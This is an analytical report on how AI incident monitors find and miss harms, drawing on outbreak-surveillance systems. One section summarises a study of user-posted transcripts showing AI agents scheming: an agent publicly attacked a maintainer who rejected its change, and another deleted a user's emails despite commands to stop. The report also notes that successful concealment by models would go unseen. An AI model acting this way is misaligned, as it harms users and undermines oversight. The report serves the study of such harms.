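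A monitor controls only the last two filters. If it captured and accepted every public report about stopped benefits, it would have 20 entries instead of four and would still be missing 980 cases. Adding more newspapers would not recover those cases, because no newspaper reported them. The monitor would need a different kind of source, one that reaches people before a journalist does or without a journalist.

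An analyst who has only guesses for the pass rates should treat the four entries as a minimum and not estimate a total from them. Dividing the four entries by the overall pass rate of 0.4% gives the correct total of 1,000 here only because the rates in the table are made up and therefore known exactly. If each of the six rates were really two-thirds of the figure in the table, the true total would be about 11,400.

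An independent count of the same harm gives a better idea of what is missing. Even the robotaxi column looks generous by this test. The US road safety regulator counted about seven times as many crashes in 2024 as the number of incidents Abraham and colleagues could draw from the AI Incident Database for more than ten years. The two definitions differ, and many of the regulator's crashes were presumably too minor for the news, but the gap is so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it. Most AI harms have no such independent count.

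### What the AI monitors contain

Researchers have measured several imbalances in the AI incident collections. Most of these measurements describe what a collection contains, which is easier to establish than what it misses.

**Language.** *From Incidents to Insights* notes that the AI Incident Database's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media. In May 2024 the database drew most on the Guardian, the Verge, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Wired, Vice, Reuters and the BBC. The OECD's software has wider coverage, and six of the ten entries dated 10 November 2026 on its live list were about countries where English is not the main language, including Serbia, Bulgaria and South Korea.

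**Region.** A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), records the country of each incident. Agarwal and Nene found that 46.9% of its 905 incidents concerned the United States alone, compared with 6.5% for the United Kingdom, 5.9% for China and 2.3% for India. In *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, Iradukunda (2026) reports that Africa, with more than 1.5 billion people, averaged about 1.3% of the OECD monitor's incidents and 4.2% of the AI Incident Database's between February 2020 and July 2026. Most of the African incidents were deepfakes, scams and other harms that happen in public view. The AI Incident Database, which is smaller and edited by hand, covers Africa better than the automated OECD monitor, perhaps because its editors look through African news sites and fact-checking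 services.

Some of the regional gap in recorded incidents may be real, because fewer people can be harmed by AI where fewer people use it. Nobody has good enough figures on use to tell how much of the gap comes from lower use and how much from missed incidents. Outbreak systems have a similar difficulty with influenza, which they detect better in some countries than in others. But Iradukunda also points to research showing that AI models tend to behave less safely in languages with little training data, many of them African. If so, monitoring is weakest in some of the places where a given amount of AI use is most dangerous.

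**Company.** *Whose Risks Count?* merges data from all three collections. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that the researchers could match to a company listed in the United States. These companies also have enormous numbers of users, so the figure does not prove that the press covers them disproportionately. Still, a monitor has very little information about the failures of mid-sized software vendors.

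**Type of harm.** Incident databases miss some types of harm partly because of how they define an incident. AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public", so it excludes slow or private harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on artists' work. A copyright violation today can become an entry, but a gradual fall in the value of human artists' work has no specific date to record.

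The same gap appears in a study of harms to children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathered 1,331 child-related incidents from the three collections and concluded that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion were probably under-counted, because they rarely produce an event to report. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child.

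### What other sources would add

Each of the sources below helps with some of the six filters and brings its own distortions.

| Source | Harms it can add | Main distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users post | Odd behaviour too technical or minor for the press | Over-represents programmers and enthusiasts; fakes; misses whatever the user didn't notice |
| Court filings | Harms that a company or criminal kept quiet | Arrive late; need an identifiable victim and somebody worth suing or prosecuting |
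| Company disclosures | Failure rates that only the operator can measure | The company chooses what to publish; one that looks harder finds more |
| Insurance claims | Losses that businesses settle in private | Cover only the insured; may not record that AI was involved |
| Hotlines | Private harms, in the victim's own words | Volume depends on publicity and trust; repeated and mistaken reports |
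| Local-language partners | Harms in regions and languages the monitor can't read | Uneven coverage from partner to partner; translation errors |

Mandatory reports to regulators would help with disclosure too, but the public rarely gets to see them.

### Transcripts posted by users

People who use AI tools often post a screenshot when something goes wrong. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used such posts to look for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, or goals that differ from what the system's developer or user intended. Researchers had mostly observed scheming in laboratory tests, which critics had called contrived. The method had four steps.

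1. **Collection.** The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They collected 3,391,950 posts.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, reduced these to 183,420.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post showed clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and that a mundane explanation was less plausible. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
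4. **Merging.** Software grouped posts about the same occurrence, and the researchers checked 14 viral cases by hand. This left 698 incidents, about one for every 4,900 posts collected.

In the highest-scoring case, which scored an 8, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. In a lower-scoring case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Newspapers would rarely report a case like the second one. The researchers found that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of their incidents.

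The monthly count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't claim that models became more inclined to scheme. Several companies released new AI agents in those months, and people may have used agents more or changed their posting habits.

The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. The model's scores agreed well with human judgement on 52 test posts. Its agreement with the consensus of two experts was 0.77, compared with 0.70 between the experts. But the researchers had picked those posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for. In the real stream, fewer than one screened post in 200 reached the cut-off, and when so few posts qualify, even an accurate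 scorer can produce many false positives.

A link to a shared chat is hard to forge, but anyone can doctor a screenshot. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, and they accept that some fakes will have got through. They also can't always distinguish an agent that worked around an instruction from one that misunderstood it. X has many software developers, so coding agents dominate the examples, but developers whose employers forbid sharing won't post anything.

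Scheming poses a deeper problem because users can only report deception they notice. The transcripts they post therefore reveal clumsy deception and miss what models conceal successfully, so a falling count could mean either that models have become more honest or that they have become better at hiding their actions.

### Courts, companies and insurers

Court records can reveal AI incidents that somebody wanted to hide. One OECD entry from November 2026 concerns a man in Britain who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. Forged documents are meant to pass as genuine, so without an investigation nobody would have had a reason to call them an AI incident. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. These additions should improve validation as well as coverage, because a court has tested the facts by the time it rules, whereas the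 complaint that opens a lawsuit contains only one side's allegations.

Lawsuits also miss some incidents, because a person must know they were harmed, have the money or a lawyer to sue, and be able to name a defendant. The family in the benefits example would probably meet none of these conditions. Harms to society at large are even less likely to lead to a lawsuit, because no one person has a claim.

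Company disclosures could cover incidents that other sources miss, since the operator has the logs. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that matter to the business, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* tests whether their filings cover the AI harms that later occur. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from the three collections and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, then used a language model to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

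In half of those cases (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and security flaws, but only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80% that same month.

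The researchers checked whether this pattern could arise only because some companies disclose more types of risk than others. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data. The researchers favour the explanation that companies mention a harm in their filings once it can cost them money.

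Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, and this smaller number matters more to someone building a monitor. An incident usually counted as "covered" because a filing contained a general warning, such as that AI products may produce inaccurate output, and no analyst could detect an event from that. Even these filings are unavailable for much of the industry, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the Commission. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

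The study's incidents come from news-based collections, so it shows how rarely filings mention harms that the press had already reported. A monitor would want filings for the harms the press missed, and the study can't show how often filings mention those.

Voluntary disclosures can be far more useful. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide on figures that OpenAI chose to publish. But a company that publishes such a figure looks worse than one that never counted. And when a company improves its detection, its reported failures may rise even though the product hasn't changed.

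Insurers see losses that neither courts nor investors hear about. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a shared incident database that would combine public reports with insurers' private data. They cite the precedent of medicine, where pooled malpractice claims helped reduce deaths. But most AI risk now falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI. A claims handler who pays for a leaked customer list may have no reason to record that an AI agent leaked it, so the case is lost at the attribution filter, as many news stories are.

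### Hotlines and local partners

A hotline lets the harmed person report directly, which could supply the accounts that are missing from the 1,331 incidents involving children. Medicine has a model in Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts reports of side effects from patients themselves. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that nobody can vouch for every such report, but that the reports are valuable evidence when analysed together. A hotline for AI harms would still receive no reports from people who don't know that an AI system made the decision about them. A television item about the hotline could also double the calls in a week without any change in the number of harms.

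Closing the regional gap requires someone who reads the local press and, ideally, knows people it doesn't cover. GPHIN employed multilingual analysts, who helped write the search terms for its nine languages. Few AI monitors could afford to do the same. The AI Incident Database's *Multilingual Incident Reporting* describes a cautious plan to add one language at a time, starting with Spanish, and gives an example of how badly machine translation can go wrong. However, translation only helps with reports that already exist.

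Iradukunda argues for supporting African researchers, journalists and civil society groups who can document harms where they happen. Her main example is a July 2026 report that the terrorist group Boko Haram had bypassed the safeguards on several of the best-known AI models and used them to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. The same models are available almost everywhere, so the finding was as relevant to London as to the Lake Chad region. Partners will tend to find the kinds of harm they already look for, such as terrorism for a group that studies it or deepfakes for a fact-checking organisation.

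A sensible way to choose among these sources is to take one harm at a time, find the filter where most cases disappear, and add the source that can catch them there. That would be a legal aid group or a hotline for stopped benefits, and transcripts for coding agents that delete files.

Adding a source will abruptly raise the total, even if incidents have not become more frequent. The AI Incident Database, for example, would have grown by almost half if it had taken in all 698 scheming incidents. Scales and colleagues avoided this confusion by keeping their two feeds separate. A monitor can do the same by recording which source first supplied each entry.

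## Combining monitors, software and analysts

An organisation that wants to follow AI incidents can build its own monitor or pool what existing monitors collect. Health agencies faced the same choice in 2009, when the Global Health Security Initiative, an informal partnership of governments, asked whether seven outbreak-detection systems would be more useful on a single platform. Two studies of those systems measured what pooling adds, and the second also compared systems run mostly by software with those run by analysts.

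### Seven systems and 29 bird flu events

In *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting* (2013), Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues tested the systems on A/H5N1 influenza, a bird flu that occasionally infects people. Countries must report it to the WHO or the World Organisation for Animal Health, so official notices could serve as the reference record. The record for March 2010 contained 29 events, 14 in humans and 15 in animals. Besides ProMED, GPHIN, HealthMap and MedISys, the test covered Argus (Georgetown University), BioCaster (Japan's National Institute of Informatics) and Puls (University of Helsinki).

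The first test imitated an analyst's daily work. The researchers gathered the bird flu signals that each system produced in March and counted how many of the 29 events it had reported before the official notice. They left out GPHIN because they couldn't extract its data in a usable form.

| System | Signals | Events caught early | Share of the 29 events | Signals per event caught | "Effective" predictive value |
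|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED | 37 | 9 | 31% | 4 | 24% |
| Puls | 80 | 11 | 38% | 7 | 14% |
| BioCaster | 95 | 11 | 38% | 9 | 12% |
| Argus | 103 | 9 | 31% | 11 | 9% |
| HealthMap | 126 | 11 | 38% | 11 | 9% |
| MedISys | 347 | 11 | 38% | 32 | 3% |
| All six pooled | 788 | 21 | 72% | 38 | 3% |

No single system caught more than 11 events, while the six together caught 21. An agency that read only ProMED would have seen 37 signals and caught nine events. Adding the other five systems would have brought 12 more events but also 751 more signals, or about 63 for each extra event.

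The table can't be used to rank the systems, because they had different designs and purposes and because the researchers collected three sets of signals as they came in and three afterwards. The researchers warn against comparing one system with another.

In the last column, a signal counted as a success only if it was the system's first report of a real event and came before the official notice. All other signals counted as failures, including repeat reports of a real outbreak and correct reports that arrived on the day of the notice or later. The 3% figure therefore does not mean that the other 97% of signals were false alarms, and the researchers note that many of them were duplicates.

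Pooling reports from several systems increases duplication. Taken separately, the six systems made 62 timely first reports, but these covered only 21 different events. When the researchers combined the systems, the other 41 reports became duplicates and so counted as failures. Software that recognised duplicates could have removed all 41 without losing an event.

In the second test, the researchers searched all seven systems for the earliest mention of each event, with no limit on the date. Individual systems found between 38% and 72% of the events before the official notice, and the pool found 27 of the 29, or 93%. The pool's average lead was 10.2 days, compared with 2.2 to 7.8 days for individual systems. Some of that gain is automatic, since the pool takes its date from whichever system was first. A better argument for pooling is that six events were each found by only one system, so an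 agency without that system would have missed the event until the official notice.

The true figure probably lies between 72% and 93%. The 93% is too optimistic for daily work because people who search an archive already know what they are looking for. The 72% is too low because the first test counted an event as missed if the systems had picked it up in February. Both figures come from one month and one well-known disease, and neither covers outbreaks that governments never reported.

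### When monitors copy each other

Pooling works best when each monitor misses different events. If the six systems in the first test had missed events independently, the pool should have caught about 27 of the 29 events instead of 21. The February rule accounts for some of the shortfall, since it could count the same event as a miss for all six systems. But the systems also drew on much of the same news, and some drew on each other's reports.

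In the second study, Barboza and colleagues measured this copying, using the French institute's weekly bulletin as their reference record. They took 86 of the bulletin's 132 events from 2010, leaving out global overviews, follow-ups and events that were not infectious diseases. Two epidemiologists then searched six systems for the first signal about each event and noted the signal's source. This time the study excluded bird flu and Puls.

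| System | Type | Signals taken from another of the six | Events found before the bulletin | Found before the bulletin without another system's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCaster | Automated | 49% | 73% | 43% |
| HealthMap | Mostly automated | 39% | 85% | 50% |
| MedISys | Automated | 41% | 78% | 51% |
| Argus | Moderated | 1% | 71% | 70% |
| GPHIN | Moderated | 1% | 72% | 72% |
| ProMED | Moderated | 1% | 72% | 71% |

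Copying helps a single system catch more events, but it causes problems for people who read several systems. Staff at the health agencies in the bird flu study routinely used between four and seven. An official who saw the same outbreak on ProMED, HealthMap and MedISys might reasonably think three sources had confirmed it, when two had copied the third. Copying can also make estimates of missed incidents unreliable when they are based on the overlap between monitors.

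Outbreak systems still share sources. HealthMap and the Australian system EPIWATCH both use WHO reports, while HealthMap also takes in ProMED reports and EPIWATCH also uses Google News, according to a comparison in *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*.

GPHIN's contribution to EIOS has been useful to South Korea. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, compared the events the country's disease control agency detected from June to October 2023 with those the WHO posted. Of 15 events on both lists, the agency had found eight through EIOS, on average 20 days before the WHO posted them. Three of the articles behind those eight came through GPHIN. The agency learned of the other seven events from the WHO, so the 20-day average covers only the events it detected early.

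The AI monitors overlap too. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news stories. They searched both for American cases from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories, which discuss a trend instead of a single case. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, six of which described individual cases. An organisation that added the two sets of entries together would have counted 89 incidents when there were at most nine individual cases, and fewer if some appeared in both monitors.

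### More sources or different sources

A large pool can also add very little. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, tested this at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. For two weeks in July 2023, the analyst on duty screened the institute's usual selection of 56 EIOS sources while an evaluator screened more than 1,000. The institute reported 20 signals in that time. Its usual sources contained 15 of them on the day of screening, and the larger set contained 16. The larger set was faster by a median of half a day, but it produced 35,546 articles instead of 1,138, about 31 times as many. (The paper says 35 times.)

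The remaining four signals came from restricted official channels, such as the European Union's early-warning system. The institute therefore gained more signals from a few sources of a different kind than from hundreds of the same kind, which added one.

The comparison somewhat favours the short list. The 20 signals were those the institute's own team had chosen to report, so an outbreak that appeared only in the larger set was less likely to be counted. The comparison also covered only two weeks. But the result fits the bird flu study, where the pooled systems had separate designs and, in several cases, separate staff who chose their own sources. The institute also found that 21 of its 56 sources were inactive, which had gone unnoticed because nobody routinely checked them.

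For AI incidents, court filings or a partner who reads Swahili-language news would probably be a better addition than a second automated scan of the same international news, because they would add more incidents per hour of reading.

### What the analysts added

In the second study, the moderated systems found about 70% of the events before the bulletin without using signals from other systems, compared with about half for the automated systems. When signals taken from other systems are counted, the automated systems found as many events before the bulletin as the moderated ones, and HealthMap found the most. After adjusting for language, region, disease and whether the cases were human or animal, Barboza and colleagues estimated that moderated systems had a 53% higher rate of independent early detection (95% confidence interval 34% to 75%). They attribute the difference to the human analysts.

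The true advantage may be smaller, because the epidemiologists recorded only the first signal that each system received about an event. Suppose that HealthMap copied a report of an outbreak from ProMED on Monday and found the outbreak in a newspaper on Wednesday, still a week before the bulletin. The study would count this as a failure of independent detection, although HealthMap would have found the outbreak in time without ProMED. Barboza and colleagues therefore call their independent detection rates lower limits. The undercount is largest for the systems that copied most, so correcting it would narrow the gap.

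The reference record may also have favoured the moderated systems. The French institute used systems like the six being compared to find events for its bulletin, so an outbreak that all six missed was unlikely to appear there. This helps explain why the six together found 98% of the events before publication. In the survey that accompanied the bird flu study, users from health agencies, including the French institute, mostly relied on ProMED and GPHIN to find new outbreaks and on the other systems to learn more about outbreaks they already knew about. If the French analysts worked the same way, the bulletin would contain more of the events that ProMED and GPHIN were good at finding.

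The study compared three moderated systems with three automated ones, and the two groups differed in more than moderation. Official sources and expert contributors supplied about a quarter of ProMED's signals and a third of Argus's, but no more than 12% of any automated system's. These sources can't fully explain the difference in performance, though, because GPHIN did just as well with 93% of its signals from the media.

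Even if moderated systems have only a reduced advantage, cutting their analysts to save money would hurt automated systems too, because the automated systems kept up partly by copying the moderated ones. If ProMED and GPHIN had dismissed their analysts in 2010, HealthMap and MedISys would also have detected fewer outbreaks early. AI monitoring similarly depends on the few editors who look through local newspapers, since monitors that only collect from one another would find nothing new.

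### What language models change

The automated systems of 2010 relied on keywords and simple statistical classifiers. In the moderated systems, paid analysts did tasks such as translating articles and judging whether they described new outbreaks. Language models now do much of that work cheaply, so the 53% figure is a poor guide to how much analysts would add today. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with systems built on language models.

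Outbreak services have begun to use language models. EPIWATCH has custom models built on OpenAI's technology, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*, a review of the field. The WHO's *eios collaboration* page describes software for EIOS that can use language models among other techniques. The software can read images and PDF documents as well as web pages, and extract figures such as the number of suspected cases.

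Radio may be the most valuable addition. Morgan (2025), in slides on the WHO's work, describes software that monitors online and FM stations, transcribes the speech and passes possible signals to EIOS. The project covers South Sudan and Tanzania and uses speech recognition adapted to African languages and dialects. News of sick cattle on local radio may never appear in print, so the software adds a source that the other systems don't already share.

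Published accuracy figures are less informative than they look. EpiGIS Pro, a platform that uses a language model to turn news articles into structured records of disease events, has a 92.4% extraction success rate, according to the paper describing it. That figure measures how often the software produced a usable record from an article, not how many outbreaks the platform missed or how many of its records described real outbreaks.

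*Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* compared GPT-4's classifications of social media posts about outbreaks of conjunctivitis, an eye inflammation, with those of people who had no clinical training. When the raters classified outbreaks as infectious, allergic or environmental, they matched GPT-4's labels with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.84. (Specificity here is the share of posts GPT-4 left out of a category that the raters also left out.) Because GPT-4's labels were the standard, these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. In real posts, as opposed to ones the researchers had generated, agreement was much lower for one severe form of the disease.

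### Language models as readers of AI incidents

Tests on AI incidents have used human judgement as the standard. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo read the summaries and linked articles of 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC and identify what had been done to repair the harm and by whom. On a subset of 200 incidents, the model matched the human coding 87% of the time for the type of action and 79% of the time for the people or organisations involved. That is accurate enough to describe broad patterns, but about one in five labels for those involved would be wrong.

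Human raters also disagree with one another, so a fairer test is whether a model disagrees with them more than they disagree among themselves. Mengesha and colleagues ran this test on two of their monitoring questions, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model. The model agreed with the human raters more than they agreed with one another, with average scores of 0.69 for autonomous vehicle injuries and 0.81 for chatbots and self-harm.

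The comparison has some weaknesses that the overall scores don't show. The model did worse than the humans at recognising whether a vehicle report described the harm in question, scoring 0.51 against their 0.80. One of the few raters agreed with the model so perfectly that the researchers suspect this person had seen its answers. They ran the model once and describe the exercise as a sanity check.

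A monitor can also have several models classify each incident and treat disagreement as a warning. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) did this with 6,639 incidents to check a well-known list of security risks against real cases. Three language models independently assigned each incident to one of 20 categories or marked it "out of scope", and the majority label was used. Incidents on which the models could not agree went into a low-confidence group, which is a sensible group for an editor to focus on. The researchers trust their results less for the 342 incidents written like journalism than for the security incidents, a limitation that matters for AI incident monitors because most of their input is journalism.

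Agreement among models has the same limitation as agreement among monitors. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, just as three newspapers may print the same agency story. If three models label an article an "incident", that should not count as three confirmations. The models' only information about the event also comes from that article.

The models in these tests are far weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so current ones should make fewer reading errors. A larger limitation is that all three tests used entries already in a collection, so they measure how well a model labels a known incident but not how many incidents it would wrongly discard while screening a day's news.

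### Recognising the same incident twice

Pooling depends most on removing duplicates, and software does this well in tests. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used 3,805 reports and 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They trained a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a given report.

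The right incident was among the top three for 98% of the test reports. With only the title, the figure fell to 77%, and a traditional method based on shared words reached 58%. In another test, the researchers added training reports in chronological order, as a real database would receive them. The figure dipped to 88% partway through and reached 95% with the full training set.

In this test, however, every report belonged to an incident already in the database. The software was therefore never tested on new incidents, for which the right answer is "none of these" and which matter most to an early-warning service. Russo and colleagues designed the software to help editors, who would choose from the ranked list, and had not yet tried it in the database's daily work.

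Similar text can also describe different events. Paeth and colleagues cite crashes involving the same car model and driving system. Reports often lack the technical detail to tell the crashes apart, and a story about a regulator's investigation may group a dozen of them. The editors call an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one. A program that merges similar reports would count ten variants as one incident, hiding repetition that a safety regulator would want to see.

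Disinformation campaigns cause the opposite problem. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and another for Russia's wider use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine. The deepfake is arguably part of that wider effort, so it would be wrong either to merge the entries or to treat them as unrelated.

### A design for pooling

An AI incident monitor that combines reports from other monitors should therefore record each report's original source and link duplicates without deleting them. A workable procedure has five steps.

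1. **Keep each entry as it arrived**, with the name of the monitor that supplied it and the date.
2. **Trace the original source.** Software can follow links and credits back to the first publisher, and an editor can check the important cases. If 40 newspapers carry one agency story, the pool has one source.
3. **Suggest matches.** Software lists the most similar incidents, always with "none of these" as an option.
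4. **Choose the relationship.** The entry may describe the same event, a later development, a variant or a trend. An editor decides when the models disagree or the harm is severe.
5. **Link the entries.** If an editor later finds that two incidents were wrongly joined, the original records are still there to separate.

Suppose a local newspaper in Portugal reports on 3 March that a hospital's triage software sent home a patient who later died. The table shows five invented entries that reach the pool over the following month.

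| Entry | Supplied by | Original source | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency story, 4 March | OECD monitor | Local newspaper | Same event, no new source |
| British newspaper story, 5 March | AI Incident Database | Local newspaper, through the agency | Same event, no new source |
| Hospital's statement, 6 March | Editor's own search | Hospital | Same event, new source |
| Magazine feature on AI in hospitals, 20 March | OECD monitor, as a new incident | Local newspaper, cited in passing | Trend story; link but do not count |
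| Death at a second hospital with the same software, 2 April | Local partner | Patient's family | New event, variant of the first |

With the links in place, the pool has two events, and anyone who looks up the first can see that it is based on two original sources. Counting entries would give five incidents. Merging all similar entries would give one and omit the second death, the most important news in the table.

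Software can do most of the translating, first screening and matching. Analysts are more useful for doubtful matches and for sources that no feed covers. When the monitor adopts a new model, it should run the model on old entries too, so that the effects of new software are not mistaken for a real change in incidents. The OECD is doing this with the incidents it collected before November 2024.

The monitor could also use the records of original sources to decide which feeds to keep. It can count the events that each feed supplied first and did not copy from another feed in the pool, as Barboza and colleagues did for the outbreak systems. It can drop a feed that supplies thousands of entries but no events of its own, but should probably keep a small one that finds three incidents a year that nobody else reports.

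## Keeping alerts few enough to be read

Pooling monitors brings in more incidents, but also more text that somebody has to read. People who receive too many warnings start to skim them, put them off or ignore them. This is called alert fatigue, and it is familiar to nurses who hear bedside monitors beep all day. In incident monitoring, analysts can have more signals than they can examine, so a report of a real event sits unread. Recipients, such as ministers or regulators, can also get so many alerts that they stop opening them. The software that selects reports for analysts can let through a lot of rubbish, because examining doubtful material is their job. Ministers have other work, so the selection for them needs to be much stricter.

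### From 7,000 articles to ten

GPHIN's analysts read about 3,500 articles on an ordinary day and publish 1,000 to 1,500 of them in a database that subscribers can search, according to the External Review Panel. They choose only five to ten for the Daily Report, an email of short summaries that goes to just under 500 Canadian officials at 8:30 a.m. An official therefore sees about one in 1,000 of the 7,000 articles that GPHIN collects each day, but a specialist can still find many of the others in the database.

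During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Daily Report grew to 50 or 60 articles a day. At first GPHIN's analysts covered the new disease in separate Special Reports, and from early February 2020 they also gave it a separate section in the Daily Report. Readers looking for other news could skip that section.

The WHO starts with far more material, as EIOS processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day. WHO staff saw its throughput rise tenfold in the early days of COVID-19. Since June 2026, the WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) has published how many items remain after each stage of selection. Every item screened counts as a "raw signal", but only a few dozen a week meet the threshold for assessment. The table compares two of those weeks with an ordinary day at GPHIN and the five months that Kim and colleagues studied at South Korea's disease control agency.

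| | Collected | Kept after selection | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPHIN, ordinary day | 7,000 | 1,000–1,500 | 5–10 in the Daily Report |
| WHO, 15–21 June 2026 | 666,000 | 36 | 23 escalated |
| WHO, 17–23 August 2026 | 604,275 | 31 | 21 escalated |
| South Korea, June–October 2023 | 99,945 | 2,844 | 96 events shared outside the agency |

WHO staff verified four new events in the June week and two in the August week, or one for every 170,000 to 300,000 items. This ratio is rough because some of the events may have come from earlier weeks' signals.

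The amount of text collected does not reliably predict how much work will follow. The WHO screened slightly more items in the week of 10 August than in the following week, but kept only 20, compared with 31 the week after. The choice of sources affects workload more. In the German test by Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, the usual sources required screening about 76 articles for each signal found, while the longer list required about 2,200.

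### Why most flags are false

Software could do more of this reading, but even accurate software produces mostly false flags when real events are rare. Suppose that 20 of the 3,500 articles on an analyst's screen describe real new events. A program with a sensitivity of 90% flags 18 of them. If its specificity, the share of irrelevant articles that it correctly leaves out, is 95%, it also flags 174 of the 3,480 irrelevant articles. The analyst gets 192 flags, of which about 9% are correct.

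| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 | 174 | 9% |
| 99% | 18 | 35 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 18 | 3 | 84% |

If each flag takes 20 minutes to check, the program with 95% specificity creates 64 hours of checking a day and the one with 99% creates about 18. Raising the sensitivity hardly helps, because even if a program found all 20 events at 95% specificity, only 10% of its flags would be real events.

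The same program would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant articles, where about 95% of its flags would be correct. The OECD's earlier classifier had 89% precision on its test set, and it would match that on the daily news only if incidents were about as common there.

### Alarms from rising counts

BioCaster, the automated Japanese system, grew from four languages to 13, and its developers realised that analysts needed more help finding new trends, according to *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events*. One solution is to look for sudden rises in the number of articles instead of judging each article separately. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* (Collier, 2010) tested five ways of doing this on BioCaster's data for 18 outbreaks in 14 countries over 366 days.

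The methods use the daily number of articles about one disease in one country, such as cholera in Iraq. A method called C2 takes seven earlier days as a baseline, skips the two days just before the test day, and calculates the baseline's mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ). If today's count is C, the score is

S = (C − (μ + σ)) / σ,

or zero if that is negative. Collier set the alarm to go off above 0.2. With a mean of two articles and a standard deviation of one, the alarm goes off when the count is above 3.2, which means at four articles.

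W2 is the same as C2 except that its baseline uses only weekdays. BioCaster averaged 1.37 articles per topic on weekdays and 0.49 at weekends, so with C2 a quiet weekend lowers the baseline and can make an ordinary weekday look like a surge.

Collier used 287 postings by ProMED's expert moderators as the reference record. He counted an alarm as correct if it came on the day of a posting or in the seven days before it.

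| Method | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Alarms per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-statistic | 80% | 45% | 13.8 |
| C3 | 78% | 49% | 7.7 |
| Weighted average (EWMA) | 73% | 47% | 7.9 |
| C2 | 73% | 55% | 6.0 |
| W2 | 72% | 56% | 5.6 |

W2 had the best balance of sensitivity and positive predictive value, though its lead over C2 was tiny. The F-statistic, which compares how much recent and earlier counts vary, detected more outbreaks than W2 but raised two and a half times as many alarms. ProMED's moderators posted 4.4 times per 100 days.

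These rates are for a single pair of disease and country. Across all 18 pairs, W2 produced about one alarm a day, which one person could handle. An AI monitor that followed 50 kinds of harm in 20 countries would cover 1,000 pairs and, at the same rate, produce about 56 alarms a day. The real number would probably be lower, because Collier mostly chose pairs with known outbreaks, while many of the monitor's pairs would have few incidents.

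Some of the false alarms came from misread articles. One followed a story about Guyana buying yellow fever vaccine from Brazil, and others linked yellow fever to Senegal because a WHO reference laboratory is there. Today's language models should make fewer such mistakes, but the detection methods would still handle gradual growth badly. If articles increase a little each week, the baseline rises too and the increase never looks unusual. All five methods did well on the short spikes of bird flu news from Egypt and badly on the long rise of influenza in the United States in 2009. They could also miss an AI harm that spreads steadily, as voice-cloning scams might.

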